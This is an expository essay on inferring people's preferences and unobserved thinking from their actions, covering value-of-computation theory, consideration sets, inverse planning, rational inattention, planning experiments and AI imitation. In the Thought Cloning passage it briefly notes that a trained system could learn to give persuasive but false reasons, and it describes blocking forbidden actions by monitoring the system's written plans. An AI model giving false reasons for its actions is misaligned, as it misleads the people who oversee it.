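- A *computation* is one step of thought. She can't foresee its result, but given b she can say how likely each possible result is. Whatever it turns out to be, she adds it to the list.
- The *stop action*, ⊥, ends the thinking. She then takes the option with the highest expected value given b.
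- The *reward* is −c for each computation, where c is the cost of a step of thought. On stopping, she also receives the expected value of the option she takes.

If she performs N computations and stops in the knowledge state b_N, the value of her way of thinking is

V = E[max μᵢ(b_N) − cN]

where μᵢ(b_N) is the expected value of option i given what she then knows, and the maximum runs over her options. The first term measures the quality of the decision and the second the cost of reaching it. A rule that picks a computation in each knowledge state is a policy for thinking. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) treats such rules as mathematical descriptions of the strategies people use to choose and plan.

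For example, suppose the researcher can answer her colleague by a familiar method, which is certain to be worth 1, or by a new one, which she thinks is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. If she chooses now, each method has an expected value of 1. If she first works out in her head what the new method is worth, she will use it if it is worth 2 and use the familiar one otherwise, which gives her 1.5 on average. The thinking therefore improves her decision by 0.5 on average, and is worth doing if it costs less than that. At a cost of 0.2, its net value is 0.3. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the *value of computation* in this way, as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the thinking. An ideal thinker stops when no computation has a positive value.

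Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations such a thinker performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, which in this example is 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5. This holds even if each step yields only a partial clue, but it limits only the average. When noisy clues happen to cancel out, she is back where she started, so if thinking was worthwhile then, it still is. She may therefore think for longer than the decision justified without making a mistake at any point, so a ten-minute gap in a log doesn't show that the question was important.

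People seem to ration their thinking roughly as this theory suggests. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, had 50 people solve 50 small mazes on a screen and timed the pause before each first move. Their model balances the reward for reaching the goal against the amount of planning, measured by how far a plan departs from moving at random. People paused longer at mazes where the model predicted more planning at the start. The model explained only 12% of the variation between mazes in average pause length, but the workload of a standard search algorithm explained almost none.

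People also differ in how much they like or dislike mental effort. He and Lieder (2025), in *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, analysed a task in which they could count steps of planning as clicks. About 35% of participants were best described by models in which effort was pleasant or unpleasant to a degree that varied from person to person. So two people who want the same results may act differently because one of them dislikes thinking. With practice, the share of participants using the strategy best suited to the task rose from under 1% on the first trial to about 29% after 120 trials, a faster rise than any of the fitted models produced.

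### Different thoughts, the same behaviour

Write z for the whole course of someone's thoughts before she acts. Her visible policy is then an average over all the courses her thoughts might take:

p(a | s) = Σ p(z | s) p(a | s, z)

Here p(z | s) is the probability that situation s prompts the thoughts z, and p(a | s, z) is the probability of action a after those thoughts. A log of her actions gives only the left-hand side, and many combinations of the two probabilities on the right produce the same result. These range from thoughts that never vary, with all the variation in her actions coming from noise in the final choice, to thoughts that determine every choice, with no noise.

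The researcher's two methods show how this misleads an observer. If a step of thought lowers her payoff by 0.2, she works through the new method and uses it whenever it is worth 2, which is half the time. If a step lowers her payoff by 0.6, she doesn't think it through. The methods then look equally good, so she picks at random and again uses the new one half the time. A machine that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice will infer in both cases that she values the methods equally, although in the first case she always preferred one by the time she chose. The results would distinguish the cases if the log included how good each answer turned out to be, because the new method always succeeds when she has thought it through before using it, and only half the time when she hasn't.

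Sometimes even the results of a person's thinking don't show how she thought. For example, a shopper might buy the cheap version of a product half the time and the good version the other half. The good one has a quality worth 5 to her and costs 4, and the cheap one has a quality worth 3 and costs 2. She may weigh quality against price, find that each item leaves her 1 better off, and pick either. Or she may attend to one feature at random, buying the cheap item when she thinks of price and the good one when she thinks of quality. Both explanations predict the same purchases until something in the shop changes.

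| | Shopper who weighs both features | Shopper who attends to one at random |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the good item on an ordinary day | 50% | 50% |
| Buys it after a reminder about price | 50% | Less than 50%, and never if the reminder always works |
| Buys it after its price rises from 4 to 4.10 | Never | 50% |

The reminder makes no difference to the first shopper, because she has already taken the price into account. She was exactly indifferent before the price rise, so the rise makes her always buy the cheap item. The second shopper doesn't respond to the rise, because half the time she isn't thinking about price and the other half she was going to buy the cheap item anyway.

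Both tests have weaknesses. If the first shopper is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 instead of perfectly precise, the price rise lowers her purchases of the good item only from 50% to 47.5%, and an observer would need roughly 1,500 purchases to distinguish this drop from chance. The reminder works better for her, provided it changes only what she attends to. But she might take it as a hint that the good item is overpriced. A new price label might also draw the second shopper's attention to price. To interpret either test, the observer must assume something about how the intervention affects the shopper's thinking.

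A machine that only predicts purchases on ordinary days can use either explanation, but one that shops on her behalf needs the right one, because the second shopper's purchases are very weak evidence of how much she cares about quality. If the quality of the good item were worth 50 to her instead of 5, she would still buy the cheap one whenever price came to mind. A machine that assumed she was indifferent would then be very wrong, however many purchases it had recorded.

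### Options that never came to mind

A shopper may also fail to notice an item. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a supermarket that sells peanuts in an expensive, flashy packet and in a cheap, dull one that contains more. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

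The mistake is in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which sums over the options a person chose among, known as her *choice set* or *consideration set*. If that set contains only the flashy packet, she buys it with probability 1 whatever her preferences, so the purchase is no evidence about them. Suppose the robot wrongly assumes that she considered both packets. It takes β to be 1 and compares two hypotheses, that she values the flashy packet at 2 and the dull one at 1, or the reverse. Each purchase multiplies the odds that she prefers the flashy packet by about 2.7. Ten purchases turn even odds into about 22,000 to 1, although the robot has learned nothing about her taste, and further purchases will only increase its confidence.

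Freedman and colleagues simulated small grid worlds in which a robot had to infer from a demonstrated route how much a person minded crossing lava. They gave the person and the robot different sets of possible routes. In most of the randomly generated cases, this mismatch did not make the robot perform worse. They also proved that mismatches do no harm on average if the person would pick the same route from either set and each set is as likely to be hers as the robot's. Overlooking an option matters when she would have taken it if she had thought of it. The largest losses arose when each set contained routes missing from the other and only the robot's set contained the best route. The robot could then infer that the person had rejected the route she would have liked most, and in the worst case learn the opposite of her preferences.

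Such a mismatch can come from an ordinary habit of mind. In another of their simulations, the person assumed that a route had to end at the goal square, so she never considered one that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. Instead, she demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot wrongly inferred that she had rejected the lava-free route, which reduced its reward by 0.67 in a world where reaching the goal was worth 2.

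Economists face the same problem with real buyers. Goeree (2008), in *Limited Information and Advertising in the U.S. Personal Computer Industry*, dropped the usual assumption that buyers know every computer on sale and let advertising influence which ones they knew about. She estimated that prices were 19% above production costs, and attributed high markups largely to buyers' limited knowledge. In a model of fully informed buyers, taste would have to explain the same purchases. Yet predictive accuracy may not reveal which kind of model is right. *Consider or Choose?* (2023) describes customers only by the sets of products they consider, and assumes that they have no preferences within the set and pick at random. On sales data from a real market, this model predicted about as well as other advanced models of choice.

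Controlled experiments can separate the two influences by varying one of them. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) analyses an experiment that changed how hard it was for people to consider their options. The options they considered changed with the difficulty, while the data were consistent with unchanged preferences. The analysis relied on specific assumptions about how attention works and how people value risk.

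Another approach uses price changes. If everyone considers every product, raising the price of one should affect demand for a second exactly as much as an equal rise in the second's price affects demand for the first. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, show that this symmetry fails when a change in a product also changes whether people consider it, and that one can infer how often people consider it from the size of the discrepancy. In the working-paper version, Abaluck and Adams (2017) ran a laboratory experiment and used only participants' final choices to recover both what they preferred and what they had considered.

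Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) point out in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* that the test can give both false positives and false negatives. Suppose everyone considers every product, but leftover money is worth 1.5 times as much to people when they own the first product. The two responses then differ by a factor of 1.5, and an analyst who trusted the test would wrongly infer that people were overlooking some products. If people do ignore some products whatever the prices, and leftover money is worth the same with every product, the responses are symmetric and the test doesn't detect that products are being ignored.

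They also prove a more general result for people whose consideration sets don't change with prices or income. For any such population, there is another that considers every product and makes the same choices. They construct it by giving each overlooked product a value lower than any considered product's value could fall. The shopper who never saw the dull packet therefore has a counterpart who saw it and detested it, and no price change of the kind the paper studies can distinguish the two.

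A shopper who leaves the dull packet on the shelf may have overlooked it or may detest it, but for some purposes the difference doesn't matter. Bhattacharya and Martin show that both kinds of shopper need the same compensation after a price change, because neither would switch to the product as a substitute. An economist can therefore work out what a tax on peanuts would cost shoppers without knowing what they noticed. A machine deciding whether to point out the packet does need to distinguish the two, since one shopper would be grateful and the other annoyed. It could do this by making the packet so cheap that anyone who noticed it would take it, so those who still left it must not have seen it. This works only if nobody detests the packet too much to take it at any price.

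An observer can list the shopper's options because they are on a shelf. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, note that most experiments on decisions give people a set of options, whereas in everyday life people have to come up with their own. The researcher answering her colleague could type a huge number of different replies, but may have thought of only three. If a machine assumes she rejected all the others, it will draw conclusions about her from replies she never considered.

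### Whether an imitator needs the hidden steps

A machine that only imitates the researcher doesn't have to decide which of her unwritten replies she rejected. It may still have to reproduce the thinking that led to the one she wrote. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, and Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, disagreed about this in an online exchange. Kosoy had suggested that an AI could learn what a person is likely to do and select good actions from that range. Byrnes's worry concerned changes in the person's *world-model*, meaning everything she understands about how things are and how they work. The argument has five premises:

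1. People figure things out by changing their world-models, often while doing nothing visible.
2. An imitator that is to figure things out as a person does must reproduce these changes as well as the person's actions.
3. The imitator sees only the actions.
4. It takes a great many actions to pin down someone's world-model at one moment, so pinning down a change takes a great many before it and a great many after.
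5. While the person is producing all those actions, her world-model changes thousands more times, so there is no clean comparison of before and after.

Byrnes concluded, without much confidence, that an imitator probably wouldn't learn the steps by default. Byrnes accepted that a system can learn what people understand at a given time from what they write, and cited the language model GPT-3 as evidence. But few of the steps appear in what people write. At Byrnes's rough figure of five thoughts a second, the researcher has 3,000 thoughts during her ten-minute gap and then types one answer. Byrnes added that people struggle to explain how they reached an idea even a few seconds earlier.

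Kosoy disputed both the second premise and the conclusion. Almost everything has parts that nobody observes, and Kosoy expected any AI capable enough to transform society to handle a person's hidden thoughts as it would other hidden variables. Kosoy also did not think that the parts of the AI's model had to correspond to the person's actual thoughts, as long as the model predicted her actions accurately.

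Kosoy's second point is that an imitator needs only p(a | s), the left-hand side of the sum over thoughts, and may use any z that produces it. This is correct for situations well covered by the data, so either model of the shopper will imitate her perfectly on an ordinary day. But the two models predict different actions after a reminder about price, and an imitator with the wrong one stops being accurate. Kosoy's proposal allows for new situations because it uses whatever the AI can confidently predict a person might do, not only what it has seen people do. An AI that considered both models could detect that it was unable to predict the effect of a reminder. That is safer than guessing, but Kosoy's reply leaves open how an AI would become confident about new problems when a person's answer depends on their thinking and several accounts of that thinking fit the data.

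Byrnes's argument also has a gap. Its fourth and fifth premises concern a single change in a single mind, but an imitator only needs to estimate how often thoughts of a given kind occur and what people do afterwards. It can do this from the behaviour of many people working on similar problems. If thousands of students make the same error in algebra, we can infer a good deal about a step that none of them wrote down. People's inability to explain their own ideas is better evidence about the limits of introspection than about what can be inferred from large amounts of behaviour. The argument is stronger for an insight that only one person has ever had, because there are no similar cases to combine.

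Some work on imitation supports Kosoy's view that hidden variables are manageable. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues study learners imitating an expert who knows something they don't. Such a learner may copy the expert badly early in a task, but it can improve by using the whole history of states and actions, which gradually reveals what the expert knew. Similarly, the first sentence of the researcher's log may show which method she settled on and so help to predict the rest. It is less clear that a history can reveal an understanding that keeps changing as the history accumulates, as in Byrnes's fifth premise.

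Byrnes saw two ways to make the hidden steps easier to learn. One was to give the AI recordings of brain activity, which Byrnes doubted would help much. The other was to build the AI with the same kind of world-model and learning procedure as a human brain, so that matching a person's actions would tend to produce similar thoughts. Byrnes was cautiously hopeful about the second, but it replaces missing data with an assumption about how people think, and it requires knowledge of the brain's learning procedure that nobody yet has.

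Kosoy mostly had a different design in mind, in which the AI does its own thinking, understands the world better than the person does, and uses the person only as a guide to which actions to consider, so it does not need to copy anyone's changes of mind. Byrnes objected that the AI would have to find new ideas by searching through mental actions that no human had demonstrated, and that imitation would give no reason to trust that search. Kosoy answered that the AI's objective was fully specified, and that finding an efficient algorithm to meet it was a largely separate problem. This answer defines what a trustworthy search would have to achieve, but Byrnes doubted whether any algorithm good enough at finding new ideas would keep to the objective it was given.

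## How much hidden thinking can be recovered

Unrecorded thinking still leaves some evidence. An observer can assume a model of how people plan and work backwards from their actions, or compare their choices with facts they could have found out. Researchers can also set tasks in which people must click to get information, or ask people to think aloud. In the experiments so far, only the clicks record steps people actually took. The other methods produce a model of someone's thinking, and the main evidence for the model is usually that it predicts well.

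### Working backwards from a partial plan

People rarely plan a long task to the end before they start. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built this habit into a program called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, which infers someone's goal while she is still acting. The program assumes that she plans as follows:

1. She draws a search budget at random, which limits how many future situations she can consider.
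2. She searches ahead from where she is. The chance that she explores situation s next is proportional to exp(−f(s)/τ), where f(s) is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the distance from s to her goal, and τ sets how random the search is.
3. When the budget runs out, she follows the path to the last situation she considered.
4. At the end of that path, or when something unexpected happens, she plans again.

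This model puts the randomness in her thinking rather than in her choice of action, as the Boltzmann-rational model does. The program keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a possible goal with a partial plan. Whenever she acts, it extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted what she did. It occasionally drops unlikely guesses and tries variations on the likely ones. The estimated probability of a goal is the total weight of the guesses that include it. Because the program plans only about as far ahead as she has, it needs fairly little compute.

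In one test, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The agent uses its first key on a door near the gem without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, so it can never reach the gem. Earlier methods that assumed a goal is always achievable could not identify an agent's goal once the agent could no longer reach it. Sequential Inverse Plan Search can, because it assumes the agent searches only briefly for a plan, which makes such a mistake likely.

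Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge an agent's goal in ten recordings, six of which showed inefficient or failed plans. The program's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for a method that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. The two methods differed most clearly when an agent turned back. The Boltzmann method kept favouring the old goal because, under its model, agents quite often undo their own moves by chance.

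The program agreed with human observers, who could be wrong, but it also did well at identifying people's real goals. After three-quarters of each person's actions, it ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in a task with three possible goals and 73% in a task with five. These tests involved only five people, and the program had a complete list of the possible goals. It also used the same settings for everyone, under which a person considers an average of about 40 situations before acting. When a simulated planner judged distances more crudely than these settings assumed, accuracy in the five-goal task fell from 87% to 43%, partly because such a planner behaves almost at random.

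The program outputs a partial plan along with each goal, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues scored only the goals and had no record of people's plans to compare with the inferred ones. Their results support using the method to infer goals despite bad planning, which a machine that assists people would need to do, but they don't show that people had the inferred plans.

### How far ahead someone looked

Another approach also estimates how far ahead a person plans. Suppose a maze has an orange exit and a blue one, and a person walks to the blue one. She may prefer it, or she may prefer the orange one but not have looked far enough ahead to find the way. Distinguishing these explanations takes a second maze. In both mazes, the walks are equally long and the way to the blue exit is obvious, but finding the way to the orange exit requires looking 3 steps ahead in the first maze and 8 in the second.

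| What she prefers and how far she looks | First maze | Second maze |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, any distance | Blue | Blue |
| Orange, fewer than 3 steps | Blue | Blue |
| Orange, 3 to 7 steps | Orange | Blue |
| Orange, 8 steps or more | Orange | Orange |

If she goes to the orange exit in the first maze and the blue one in the second, she prefers orange and looks between 3 and 7 steps ahead. A Boltzmann model can't explain this change, because each exit is worth as much to her in the second maze as in the first and is just as hard to reach.

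Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, turned this reasoning into a general method. For person i, the probability of an action is

P(a | s) = Σ pᵢ(b) π(a | s; R, b)

where b is the amount of planning, pᵢ(b) is how often she plans that much, and π(a | s; R, b) is what someone with reward function R would do after that much planning. The method adjusts R and pᵢ together until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. This sum has the same form as the earlier sum over everything a person might think, but it reduces her thinking to a single number, b. Trying every value of b would normally be slow. The method avoids this by using planning procedures that improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. A search 20 steps deep passes through every shorter search on the way, so one run gives the results for all of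 them.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method by using it to predict the next move in mazes and chess, and to work out which of three colours a speaker was describing in a language game.

| Task | Model with no planning | Rival model of imperfect choice | Model with inferred amount of planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, simulated agents | 5% | 20% | 44% |
| Colour game, people grouped by skill | 83.3% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
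| Chess, players grouped by rating | 42.1% | 43.8% | 44.2% |

The large gain in the mazes came under ideal conditions, because the agents were programs that planned exactly as the method assumed, looking 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these distances almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors entirely to the rewards it inferred, so the method could correctly infer how far an agent looked ahead and still get the agent's rewards wrong.

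People played nearly 47,000 rounds of the colour game. A speaker can name a colour literally or think about how the listener will interpret the word. She might call a purple patch blue if the listener would take "purple" to mean the patch next to it. Here b is the number of steps of such reasoning. A model without any reasoning about the listener predicts nearly as well, so predictive accuracy gives almost no evidence that speakers reason this way. When Jacob and colleagues grouped the rounds by difficulty instead of skill, their method did slightly worse than the rival method, at 82.7% against 83.5%. But the inferred amounts of reasoning make sense. Speakers seemed to reason about the listener only in the hardest rounds, and the weakest pairs of players seemed not to do so at all.

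In chess, the inferred length of search rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. The effect of time is probably the best evidence that b measures something real, because the time players had to think is known independently of the model. However, the rival model explained the same players by how much they relied on their first impressions of a position, and this quantity showed a similar though weaker pattern. A player who searches little can look much like one who searches a lot but then trusts her instinct. The chess test also assumed that all players wanted to win instead of inferring their goals, and it used position values that a network had already learned from about 6 million moves. In the colour game, too, the training data included the colour that each speaker meant. Only the simulated mazes required the method to learn unknown preferences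 and the amount of planning together.

### Mistaken beliefs and changing goals

A person may plan far enough ahead and still go wrong because she misunderstands her situation. The Lunar Lander study by Reddy and colleagues estimated players' beliefs about how the spacecraft moved, but it could do so only because the researchers knew where each player was trying to land. The method first finds the physics that would make people's actions most sensible on tasks whose goals are known. It then keeps those physics fixed while it infers what people want in a new task.

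Knowing the goal of one task is not enough to infer a player's beliefs about what her actions do. A player who believed that every action leads straight to the best possible result would have no reason to prefer any of them, so that belief fits whatever she does. Reddy and colleagues ruled it out by using several tasks with different goals, including nine landing sites in the game. In some simulations they also assumed that people expect only results that some available action could really produce. In a simulated grid world, the estimated beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. Ordinary IRL, which assumed that the agent understood its world, failed to learn the agent's reward function there, but it succeeded when it used the estimated beliefs. A method that inferred beliefs and rewards at the same time did much worse, as the no-free-lunch theorem for planners and rewards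 suggests it would.

The human players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Reddy and colleagues then had a program replace each player's command with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players landed more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

This shows that the estimate was useful, but it is weaker evidence that the players held those beliefs. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help even a player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too slowly. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compare the estimate with what the players believed. They add that a player might know the true physics but plan with a simpler version because the true one is too hard to use.

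Goals can also change partway through a task. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) gives each recorded step a probability of serving each of several goals, and infers a separate reward function for each goal. A small neural network tracks what has happened so far, so a switch can depend on several earlier events together. In a simulated grid world, an agent became more likely to give up its goal each time it ran into a barrier. The method was not given the running count of these collisions, but its estimates followed the count closely.

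Sheng and colleagues also applied the method to ten thirsty mice in a maze. It divided their behaviour into seeking water, going home and exploring, and predicted their movements better than earlier methods. Nobody can check these labels against what the mice intended. The researchers partly chose the number of goals themselves, because the predictions kept improving as they allowed more, though the gains levelled off from about four.

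### Goals suggested by a language model

When a goal could be almost anything, researchers can't list all the possibilities in advance. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model to propose possible preferences, say 20, and to estimate how likely a person with each preference would be to take each available action. An ordinary calculation with Bayes' rule then updates the probability of each preference as the person acts.

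In the main example, someone walks past an open Chinese restaurant, sees that a Japanese one is closed, and returns to eat Chinese food. She most likely prefers Japanese food, although she never eats any. The combined method assigned a 48.4% probability to the correct order of preference (Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican), whereas GPT-4o assigned it 1.2% when asked directly. When the example was changed so that the Japanese restaurant was open and she still turned back, the combined method assigned that order 0.3%. On questions about the goals of people searching for objects in an apartment, the combined method was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, so these gaps are weak evidence of how well current models infer goals without help.

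The method takes its assumptions about how people choose from a language model trained largely on human writing. This offers one way to supply the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary, without anyone writing them down. The method also takes on the model's faults, and Gelpí and colleagues warn that the model may propose biased or stereotyped explanations. Their restaurant test used scripted behaviour, and the designers had decided its correct interpretation. In another test, the method inferred an office worker's tastes from four meals, only one of which reflected them, but the worker was a language model. These experiments test how well the method interprets behaviour in context, but they provide no evidence about the steps of thought that led to that behaviour.

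### Comparing choices with the facts

The methods so far start with a detailed model of planning. Economists have developed a method that assumes much less about how people think but needs better data. Taking up an observation Block and Marschak made in 1960, Caplin (2016) explains in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that ordinary records of choices mix up what people value with what they notice. An analyst can begin to separate the two by also recording the facts a person could have found out.

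Suppose half of the researcher's draft answers are wrong, and her colleague later finds out which. She scores 1 for sending a right answer or holding back a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. If she holds back 80% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, she must have noticed something about which were wrong. If she held back both kinds equally often, her choices would not show that she had noticed anything.

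Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, worked out which patterns of mistakes are consistent with someone who pays attention only as far as it is worth the cost. The pattern must meet two conditions:

- *No improving action switches.* She could not do better by replacing one of her actions with another every time she takes it. Of the answers the researcher holds back, 73% are wrong, and of those she sends, 78% are right, so she meets this condition.
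- *No improving attention cycles.* She could not gain by exchanging the ways she pays attention to different problems. Suppose she is right 90% of the time when a question is worth 1, but only 60% of the time when it is worth 10. Her expected total from one of each is 0.9 + 6, or 6.9. If she exchanged the two levels of attention, she would get 0.6 + 9, or 9.6, for the same total effort. No cost of attention can make her behaviour sensible.

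The first condition is easy to meet. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) applies it to data from an experiment with two possible states and a matching action for each. There it requires only that people take each action at least as often in its matching state as in the other, and the data clearly meet this requirement. The second condition is more demanding because it compares behaviour across problems.

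If a person meets both conditions, some cost of attention makes her choices optimal, but the data only partly determine that cost. Suppose the researcher is instead right 90% of the time when a question is worth 10 and 60% of the time when it is worth 1. The extra attention gained her 3 on the question worth 10, so it cost her at most 3. It would have gained her only 0.3 on the question worth 1, so it cost at least 0.3. An experimenter would have to test stakes between 1 and 10 to narrow this range. The shape of the cost is harder to learn. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) restates the theorem and shows that if some cost that rises with information fits the data, a convex one does too (roughly, one where each further gain in accuracy costs at least as much as the last). Data of this kind therefore can't show that the true cost isn't convex.

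Caplin and Dean prove that a person must have learned at least as much as her choices reveal, but she may have learned more. When the researcher holds back an answer, for example, she may know exactly which figure is wrong, or she may only have a feeling that something is. The method also doesn't show how she came to know it.

It also takes her payoffs as given, which is reasonable in a laboratory where the experimenter sets the prizes. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) proves that payoffs and attention costs can both be identified under further assumptions. One is that the analyst observes something that changes the cost of attention and can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Intuitively, when that cost is near zero, people seldom choose badly because they overlooked something, so their choices show what they value. The analyst can then estimate the cost of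 attention from the mistakes people make when it is high.

A shop might come close to this by printing its prices in very large type. There seems to be no equivalent for the researcher's ten minutes, since nobody can make discovering a new argument almost effortless. The method also requires data on the true state each time she chooses, which isn't available for a question that nobody can yet answer.

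### Thinking by clicking

Psychologists can record some steps of planning by hiding the information that people need. He, Jain and Lieder (2022), in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, had 208 people guide a spider through a small maze 35 times. Every place in the maze held a gain or a loss, which stayed hidden until the player clicked on it or the spider got there. Each click cost points. The experiment varied this cost and the size of the gains and losses, and gave the following average numbers of clicks per round:

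| | A click costs 1 | A click costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Values from −1,000 to 100 | 5.69 | 5.58 |
| Values from −6 to 6 | 2.59 | 0.64 |

People planned much more when the stakes were higher. When the stakes were low, the cost of clicking also affected how much they planned, but when they could lose 1,000 points at a single place, whether a click cost 1 or 5 points had no detectable effect. They learned this through practice. Over the 35 rounds, the number of clicks rose in both high-stakes groups and fell in both low-stakes groups.

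They still did not plan perfectly. In the low-stakes game, the hidden values were equally likely to be −6, −4, −2, 2, 4 or 6. Seeing one of them can raise a player's expected score by at most 2, because she can always avoid a negative value by going another way. If a click lowers the score by 5, the best strategy is never to click, so even 0.64 clicks a round was too many. He and colleagues also left out 15 people who never clicked, on the grounds that they had not planned. Any of them who played the low-stakes game had found the best strategy, so leaving them out would have made that group look worse at judging when to plan.

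In this task, the clicks are the actual steps each person took to gather information, showing which places she looked at and in what order, but they don't settle why she took those steps. In *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?*, He and Lieder (2023) used the clicks of 382 people from this experiment and a related one to fit 86 models of how people learn to plan. Models in which people gradually shift their strategy in whatever direction has worked best described about 41% of participants best. Models with no learning best described 34%, and models in which people learn the value of each planning step best described 20%. Even among the 224 people whose planning visibly changed, no single model best described more than about 11%. So a complete record of someone's steps leaves open the rule she uses to choose them, just as a complete record of her actions leaves open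 what she wants.

It is also uncertain how closely clicking resembles ordinary thought. He and colleagues treat each click as one elementary step of planning. This is reasonable because a player can't find out what lies ahead without clicking, so the record includes all the information she gathers. But the need to click also makes the task unusual, because each click gives the player a new fact, whereas the researcher spends much of her ten minutes working with things she already knows. The player also sees every possible step on the screen and knows its price. The researcher has to think of an approach before she can decide whether to pursue it, and she can only guess how long it will take.

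The clicks may therefore be better evidence about how people decide when to stop looking than about how they come up with ideas. Even the evidence about stopping is weaker when people plan in their heads, as they did in the mazes where Ho and colleagues timed their pauses. Some of this weakness may come from the measurement, because a pause is a much cruder measure than a count of clicks.

### Putting thoughts into words

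People sometimes say what they are thinking as they work, for example in videos of themselves playing games. Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, proposed training AI systems on such recordings to imitate people's thoughts as well as their actions. One part of their system writes a thought in ordinary language, based on the task, what the system has seen and its earlier thoughts. The other part chooses an action, based on the task, what the system has seen and the current thought. Training penalises both parts for departing from the demonstration, weighting thoughts twice as heavily as actions.

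The thoughts in the experiment came from a hand-written program, not from people. The program solves puzzles in a simulated building of nine rooms, where it has to fetch objects and unlock doors. Fixed rules translated its internal state into sentences such as "open red door to explore". Hu and Clune used this method to produce a million demonstrations with a thought attached to every action, then added a little random noise.

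The system learned faster than one that used behaviour cloning, and its advantage grew on puzzles that were harder than those in training. A version with almost the same design but no training on thoughts did substantially worse, so the advantage didn't come merely from a larger network. When Hu and Clune replaced the system's written thoughts with correct ones, it solved nearly all of even the hardest puzzles, which shows that the written thoughts were a cause of its actions. Hu and Clune also prevented almost all forbidden actions by stopping the system whenever it wrote down a plan to take one.

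None of this shows that a person's words cause her actions. The demonstrator's sentences were accurate because the rules derived them from the same states that produced its behaviour. A person's commentary may leave out most of her thinking, given the limits of introspection that Byrnes pointed out. Hu and Clune warn that a system could learn from people to give persuasive but false reasons. If someone acts for one reason and states another, a system trained on her commentary may learn to act on the stated reason. Replacing the system's thoughts would then change its actions, as in the experiment, even though the stated reason had not caused the person's actions.

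An early version of the system received only correct thoughts throughout training. When it later had to write its own and made a mistake, it alternated between wrong plans instead of trying something new. Hu and Clune fixed this by making the system rely more and more on its own thoughts as training went on. A record of human thinking that contained only the ideas that worked might cause the same problem, and finished answers such as the researcher's usually leave out abandoned approaches.

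*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* trains an imitator without any recorded thoughts. The designers showed GPT-4o short animations of eight demonstrations at a time and asked it to write the inner thoughts that distinguished each from the others. The imitator learned to produce similar inner speech from its own recent behaviour and to use it to guide its actions. When a robot had to turn a box into the right position, the success rate rose from 66% to 80%. In a cooking game with a simulated human partner, the pair's average score rose from 116 to 152. The designers could also steer the imitator by giving it a description of the behaviour they wanted as its first thought.

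GPT-4o could see only what the demonstrators did, so the inner speech it wrote is a description of their behaviour in the form of a thought. When the designers replaced the speech with random numbers, the imitator still did better than plain behaviour cloning, though not as well as with words. So some of the benefit doesn't depend on what the speech means. It may come from giving the imitator a signal that lets it commit to one of several ways of doing the task. If GPT-4o were shown the researcher's log, it could write a convincing monologue for her ten-minute gap, and the monologue might help a machine produce answers like hers. But nothing in the log could show whether she had thought anything like it.

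## Noisy movements and the choice of what counts as an action

The researcher's log records which keys she pressed after her ten-minute gap, but not what she thought during it. The keys she pressed may also differ from the ones she meant to press. Her decision to type a 2 is her *intended act*. Her brain then sends a *motor command*, a pattern of signals that sets how hard the muscles of her hand pull and when. The *movement* that follows depends on the command and on random disturbances in her nerves and muscles, so she may hit the 3 instead.

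The Boltzmann-rational model cannot represent this difference, because it treats all variation in behaviour as variation in choice. Suppose she always wants key A but hits its neighbour B one time in ten. With β = 1, a machine using the model will infer that A is worth ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, more to her than B, as if she valued B a little less than A and sometimes chose it. It would infer the same value even if pressing B deleted her afternoon's work.

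This matters once the machine acts for her. Suppose hitting B is really 100 worse for her than hitting A, and the machine could press the keys by a quicker method that saves her 0.5 but hits B two times in ten. By the machine's figures, the quicker method is worthwhile because the extra misses make her only 0.22 worse off, when they really make her 10 worse off.

We can add slips to the model. If her finger lands on the wrong key with probability ε, the log shows A with probability (1 − ε)π(A) + επ(B), where π is now the policy for her intended acts. This total is 0.9 in the log, but we can't tell from the log how much of the remaining 0.1 is slips.

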